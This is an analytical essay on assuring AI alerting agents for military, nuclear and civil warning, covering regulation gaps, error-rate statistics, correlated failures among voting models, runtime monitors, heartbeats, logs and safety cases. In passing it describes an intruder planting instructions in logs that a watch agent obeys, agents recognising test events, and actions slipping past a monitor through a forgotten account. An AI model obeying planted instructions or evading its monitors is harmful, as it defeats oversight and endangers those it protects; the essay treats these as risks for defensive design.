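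The narrower proposal is sensible, but it mostly clarifies the existing rule and would still not cover alert-only software. A better fix would extend the directive's testing requirements to any software that informs a decision to fire, and keep the senior review for systems that fire by themselves. The Pentagon would then have to find out how often alert-only software is wrong, without asking an under secretary to approve every update.

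### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to set limits on AI in nuclear decisions. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement sets a test for compliance or a penalty for violations.

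The Senate committee's draft for 2027 is firmer and would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes it. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

These provisions all concern the decision to launch or the steps that carry it out. The president could comply with them all while relying on a warning that no person had checked. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data, reports that 200 missiles are on their way and gives the warning a confidence score of 95%. The president has six minutes to decide alone. He can't inspect the sensors, so he depends on the score and the software that produced it.

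The score could be badly wrong even if the software did well in exercises, because attacks are far rarer in real life. If half of the alarms in the exercises were attacks but only one in 10,000 alarms in real use is, evidence that justified a score of 95% in the exercises would justify only about 0.2% in real use. A president who saw "95%" would still control the launch, but would be basing the decision on a false probability.

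AI could still have a part in missile warning. Software that compared NORAD's missile counts with the direct sensor feeds could have stopped the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 within seconds, and a faster check would give the president more time to think. None of the three provisions deals with the warning itself, as a useful rule would. Such a rule could require confirmation from two kinds of sensor before a warning reaches the president, and require officers to tell him when the sensors disagree. It could also forbid a warning from automatically starting any step that an adversary might mistake for preparation to attack.

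### The allied guidance on AI agents

The directive leaves out cyber agents, but they are a main concern of the US and allied cybersecurity agencies, which in 2026 issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents. The guidance covers what permissions an agent should have and how people should oversee it, and recommends starting with low-risk tasks. It is only advice, so a military command doesn't break the law by ignoring it.

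The advice on permissions suits a watch agent well because watching requires different permissions from acting. An agent that looks for intruders has to read logs, but it doesn't need to delete files or disable accounts. If an intruder plants an instruction in a log and the agent obeys it, an agent that can only read and send alerts will do less damage than one with an administrator's powers. It could still hide the intrusion by staying silent, so limited permissions protect much better against harmful actions than against missed alerts.

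Starting with low-risk tasks is also sensible, but a good record on them is limited evidence about harder ones. An agent might sort nuisance alerts on office laptops for six months without a serious mistake and then misjudge the first attack it sees on a command system. Before assigning it to command systems, the owner would need to test it on such attacks. It would also need closer oversight, because a periodic review can't stop an agent that acts within seconds.

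### Civil alerting under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some civil alerting systems much more closely than the Pentagon's directive regulates military ones. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, or decides who gets help first. A program that only ranks calls can be high-risk, since it may cause a death by placing a caller with a heart attack below one with a sprained ankle.

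The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. This could include an agent that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident. The Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity, so an agent that only protects the water company's computers from hackers does not qualify. The Pentagon's directive similarly does not cover cyber-defence agents.

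The Act's coverage is uneven, as earthquake warnings show. An app that tells people to take cover doesn't handle emergency calls or dispatch anyone, so it doesn't obviously fall into either category. An AI system that used the same warning to shut off a city's gas might well count as a safety component. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, which may exempt some older warning systems whatever they control.

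Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs and state how accurate the system is. The Act sets no general minimum for accuracy, so a provider could declare a high miss rate, although it would also have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions specifically. They don't have to approve each output. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications, so it would not require the second check that might have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert.

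A system in one of these categories can avoid the high-risk duties if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Software that transcribes emergency calls might be exempt, though probably not if it scores their urgency. For an alerting agent, this is a sounder boundary than the one in the Pentagon's directive, because it depends on how much the software influences the decision rather than mainly on who makes the final choice.

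The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army's missile-warning agent is exempt even if a private company built it. If a civil protection agency used the same software to decide where to send ambulances, the Act would cover that use.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Under the 2024 text, the duties on emergency dispatch and critical infrastructure were to start on 2 August 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the August 2026 date to as late as 2 December 2027. An emergency service planning to buy such a system should therefore check the deadline in the amended law rather than rely on the 2024 text alone.

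## Testing and bounding the error rates of an alerting agent

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor the EU's AI Act includes a method for establishing an alerting agent's error rate when the event it watches for may happen once in a decade or never. Leaving an agent alone on watch is justified only if there is good evidence that its errors are rare enough, given the harm each could do. Engineers use the term "assurance" for this evidence and the argument that connects it to a stated use.

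### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has run for *T* years without a false alarm. If its true rate is *r* false alarms a year and they occur at random, the chance of having none in that time is e^(−*rT*). This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. The same rule works if time is measured in hours.

Showing a rate below one false alarm in ten years therefore takes 30 years of testing with no false alarms. Ten copies running for three years would also be enough, but only if their errors are independent. If all ten read the same satellite feed, one odd reflection from a cloud, like the one that triggered a false alarm in the Soviet Oko system in 1983, could affect them all. The trial would then provide only about three years of evidence.

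A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent whose true rate is one false alarm in 30 years has only a 37% chance of completing 30 years without one. If one false alarm occurs, the tester needs about 47 years in total to support the same claim.

Testers have to measure the miss rate over real events rather than years. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 real events, all detected. A large office network might have that many intrusions, but a missile-warning agent may never have a real attack to detect.

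Work on aircraft control software shows that testing quickly becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in a million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also asked whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

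An alerting agent may have an easier target. One false alarm in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing at that level is slow but possible. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is practical in some cases and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. That is a good reason to measure an office-network agent, but it doesn't help much with a nuclear warning system that should give no more than one false warning in 1,000 years, because the test would take 3,000 years.

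### When the record stops counting

These calculations assume that the error rate stays constant. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a different sensor can change it, and earlier years without a false alarm are then evidence only about the old system. If the supplier updates the model every six months, ten independent copies run for a combined five years between updates. Even if none of them raises a false alarm in that time, testers can conclude only that the rate is below one false alarm in 20 months.

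An owner might reasonably count some of the old version's record as evidence about the new one, but there is no general formula for how much. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British policy known as JSP 936, requires teams to test both old and new behaviours after an update, because training on new data can damage abilities the system already had. Staged release limits how many machines a bad update reaches, but it doesn't replace the years of evidence lost when the system was updated.

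An adversary can make an agent's past detection rate a poor predictor of its future performance, even if the software hasn't changed. Suppose an agent detects 99% of intrusions in a fair sample. An intruder who discovers a method that the agent misses will use it every time, and the detection rate against that intruder will be close to zero. Earthquakes don't adapt to evade detection, so past performance predicts future performance much better for a seismic agent than for a cyber agent.

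### Three agents and two votes

If designers can't show that one agent is reliable enough, they may run three and require two to agree. If each agent errs independently on one case in 1,000, any given pair errs together on one case in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the vote is wrong about three times in a million. Voting also reduces misses. If each agent independently catches 99% of real events, at least two of the three catch 99.97%.

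Now suppose that a tenth of the errors have a common cause that affects all three agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for this case, in which *s* is the shared fraction and *p* is each agent's error rate:

**voted error rate = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (rate if independent)**

The first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, and the second adds less than three in a million. Their sum is over 30 times the error rate for independent agents. Because the first term doesn't depend on how many agents vote, a hundred agents would still be wrong about once in 10,000 cases.

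Testing can't easily rule out such a shared cause. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If the tester then assumed that the programs fail independently, they would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 student programs that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Across a million test cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times,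 compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, while groups of three failed on 131. But one bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, almost exactly the size of the shared error.

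### Agents built on the same model

Those agents wrote programs, but copies of one model seem to share even more of their errors when they make the judgements themselves. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model bet on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between their errors was about 0.7, so the ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten agents from different model families would be equivalent to about 2.2. The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

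If 70% of the errors in the earlier example were shared, the majority of three agents would be wrong about seven times in 10,000, compared with ten times for one agent. The owner would pay for three agents and get very little extra safety. The 70% figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the quiz covered popular misconceptions and errors may be shared less often on sensor data.

Larger models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

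*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such agreement may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. Two models that both fail on hard questions will look related even if neither influenced the other. The cause matters for explaining the pattern but makes little difference to a watch, because a decoy hard enough to fool all three agents will defeat the vote whether or not the agents are related.

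The program that counts the votes can also fail. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical-hazard statements from saved web pages. The best model made no mistakes in 90 attempts and the worst made 30. The vote was wrong once, when a server error removed one model's answer and the remaining two had to agree. Designers should therefore test how the vote handles a missing answer. The study used only nine substances, so it can't show whether the vote or the best model is more reliable in general.

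Redundancy works better when the second check shares less with the first. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear power stations is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A missile watch also needs independent confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

### Tests before the agent takes over

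Replaying recorded data is the quickest test. If the agent can process a day's records in ten minutes, ten years of records take about 25 days. But old recordings contain few of the rarest events, and sometimes none. If developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes, the recordings also become training data, as Google's rerun of the 2023 Turkish earthquake illustrates. Ministry of Defence policy therefore requires separate data for final checking. It also warns about synthetic data, because an AI system may respond to features that a person wouldn't notice. For example, an agent could detect every simulated attack by recognising some trait of the simulator.

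In a silent trial, the agent receives live data alongside the human watch, but nobody acts on its alerts. Staff later compare its record with what happened. This is the best way to count false alarms under real conditions, and mistakes do no harm. However, the trial can collect data only in real time, and an attack that both the agent and the people missed will be counted as a correct silence. The trial also doesn't show how staff will behave once they rely on the agent.

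To measure how often the agent misses events, testers can inject their own, such as a harmless copy of an attack or a simulated radar track. One a day would provide 300 tests in about ten months. If the agent missed none, testers could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate for events like those injected is below 1%. But this overall rate can hide a much higher one for a particular type of attack. If the 300 tests were split evenly among 30 types, each type would get ten tests, and ten successes would show only that the miss rate for that type is below about 26%, at the same confidence level. The agent might also recognise test events by an account name or a regular schedule, so testers need to vary both. They also need a reliable way to keep test events out of real warnings, because a corrupted test message at NORAD led to a false warning of a missile attack in 1980.

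Testers can inject faults as well as attacks, for example by disconnecting a sensor, delaying its data or sending contradictory readings. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes fault injection as a long-established way to find hidden failures, but warns that methods designed for hardware faults don't transfer easily to errors in a language model's reasoning.

### A simple monitor over a complex agent

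Developers can verify a program of a few hundred lines, though they may be unable to verify a language model with billions of parameters. The Simplex design, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, relies on such a small program. A complex controller runs the system while the small, verified program monitors the system's state. If the system nears the edge of its safe range, the program hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have also verified. On an aircraft, for example, a sophisticated autopilot might choose the route, and a simple one would take over if the aircraft descended too low.

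According to *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded work on this approach because existing methods couldn't certify highly complex autonomous software. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also sees a need to build protection into the design around an AI component, since the component's risks may be hard to quantify.

Simplex suits an agent's actions better than its alerts. A monitor can tell with near certainty whether a command would disconnect a protected radio, and block the command if so. It can also require that two kinds of sensor report a missile before an alert starts any automatic step. But it can't confirm with the same certainty that an intruder is real. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws this distinction for agents that change cloud systems, where software can strictly enforce the approval procedure but judgements about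 meaning remain probabilistic.

An alerting agent also has no obviously safe state to fall back on, whereas an aircraft can usually fly straight and level. If a monitor blocks a doubtful alert, it may cause a miss, and letting the alert through may cause a false alarm. The sensible fallback is often to pass the alert to a person, marked as unconfirmed, but this requires someone to be available.

The monitor works only on what passes through it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) excludes from its safety claim any action that takes another route and any change in the world that the monitor can't observe. If an agent can disconnect a computer through a forgotten maintenance account, even a perfect monitor on the main route won't stop it.

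### Limits, heartbeats and logs

Limits on the rate and kind of action reduce the damage from errors without making errors rarer. An agent limited to isolating three laptops an hour can wrongly disconnect at most 24 during an eight-hour night. In a real outbreak on 100 laptops, the same limit would leave 97 connected after the first hour. An attacker might also use up the allowance by triggering three harmless alerts. The agent should therefore wake somebody when it reaches the limit. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends similar fallbacks, in which a supervising program stops the agent from acting and either leaves it monitoring or refers the case to a person.

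An agent can also send a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is still running. If one is due every minute, a separate program can raise an alarm if two are missed. That program should run on another machine with its own power supply, or the same failure may stop both. An agent that is down for one hour a month will miss about one event in 730 even if it makes no other errors, and more if an attacker causes the outage or waits for it.

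A basic heartbeat shows only that some part of the program is running. Ash's file-updating script, for example, would have kept running even if Ash had stopped working. A better heartbeat sends a known test record through the sensors' normal route every few minutes and checks for the right response at the other end. Even this wouldn't reveal that the agent had become worse at recognising difficult attacks.

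Logs let reviewers count an agent's errors afterwards. They should include the data the agent received, the version of the model, and the alerts it withheld as well as those it sent, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. If an agent closes 2,000 alerts a day and reviewers check a random 300 without finding a real attack, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the closed alerts were real. The agent could still be missing nearly 20 attack alerts a day.

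Reviewers also need information from outside the system. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that commanders under pressure to move quickly may skip continued evaluation, and that an AI system's own outputs can then become the evidence that it is working. If an agent records that an attack stopped after it blocked a connection, someone should check the machine that was attacked.

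### Handing the watch back to people

When the agent fails, people have to take over, often at the worst moment. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. Those drivers were already in their seats, whereas a duty officer woken at night first has to learn what the agent was watching and why it stopped.

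Lack of practice makes it harder to take over from the agent, as it did for the Patriot crews. The University of York researchers add that the agent is most likely to need help in unusual situations that demand more skill. Ministry of Defence policy therefore treats it as essential that staff train in returning to older ways of working. A base's staff might keep watch without the agent one night a month. This costs money and slightly weakens the watch that night, but an untested fallback may not work at all. People cannot read everything the agent reads, so the fallback has to be a smaller watch, perhaps on the ten most important machines.

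### A safety case for a night watch

A safety case combines these partial measures into "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Hawkins and colleagues start with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. They split this into two claims, one about operation within a defined context and one about what happens outside that context. Each claim needs evidence or smaller claims to support it.

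Suppose a headquarters wants an agent to watch its office network at night with nobody at the console. The agent may wake an administrator and isolate office laptops, but it may not touch command systems. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| It wakes the administrator wrongly fewer than 12 times a year | Six false alarms in a one-year silent trial | A new model or a major change to the network |
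| It misses fewer than 1% of attacks of the listed types | 300 injected attacks, all detected | An attack of a different type |
| It can't isolate more than three laptops an hour or any command system | Verification of the monitor and a search for other routes | An account with forgotten permissions |
| Staff know within five minutes if it stops watching | Weekly tests in which staff disable it without warning | A fault that also disables the alarm |
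| If its data become unreliable, it stops isolating laptops and an administrator takes over within 15 minutes | Monthly drills at night | New staff who haven't practised |

The first four claims concern normal operation, and the last concerns operation outside the defined context. The false-alarm target is modest because an unnecessary call at night does little harm. A target this modest can be tested in a year, since six false alarms in that time support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 12 a year. The second claim is the weakest because the evidence doesn't cover unlisted attacks and the 1% is an average over the listed types. The headquarters could reduce this risk by keeping its existing intrusion detector running beside the agent, but it couldn't reliably estimate the remaining risk.

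Ministry of Defence policy offers a more attainable standard in such cases. Where AI replaces human decisions, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. To test this, staff could inject the same 100 attacks into the human watch and the agent's silent trial. If people caught 80 and the agent caught 95, the team would have a strong case, though a weaker one if all five attacks the agent missed were of one kind that people always caught. Hawkins and colleagues caution that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one, so a direct comparison may not settle whether the agent is safe enough.

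A well-organised safety case can still be wrong, and assessors may disagree about it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that it is hard to find objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. The York guidance covers work before deployment and focuses on a single system, so it is not enough for a team of agents that receives regular updates. In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that defence teams maintain their claims and evidence for as long as the system operates. For the night watch, changing the model would mean reviewing at least the first two rows of the table again.

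The same table for a missile-warning agent would have much less in its middle column. The agent's owners could verify the limits on its actions and test its heartbeat, but they would have no real attacks to count and perhaps only a few years of operation between updates. JSP 936 recommends that an expert check the output whenever AI supports an important or risky decision, and it forbids adopting AI where uncertainty about its behaviour creates too much risk. Under that policy, the agent could compare sensors and wake the officers, but its owners would find it very hard to justify sending its warning onward without an officer checking it.
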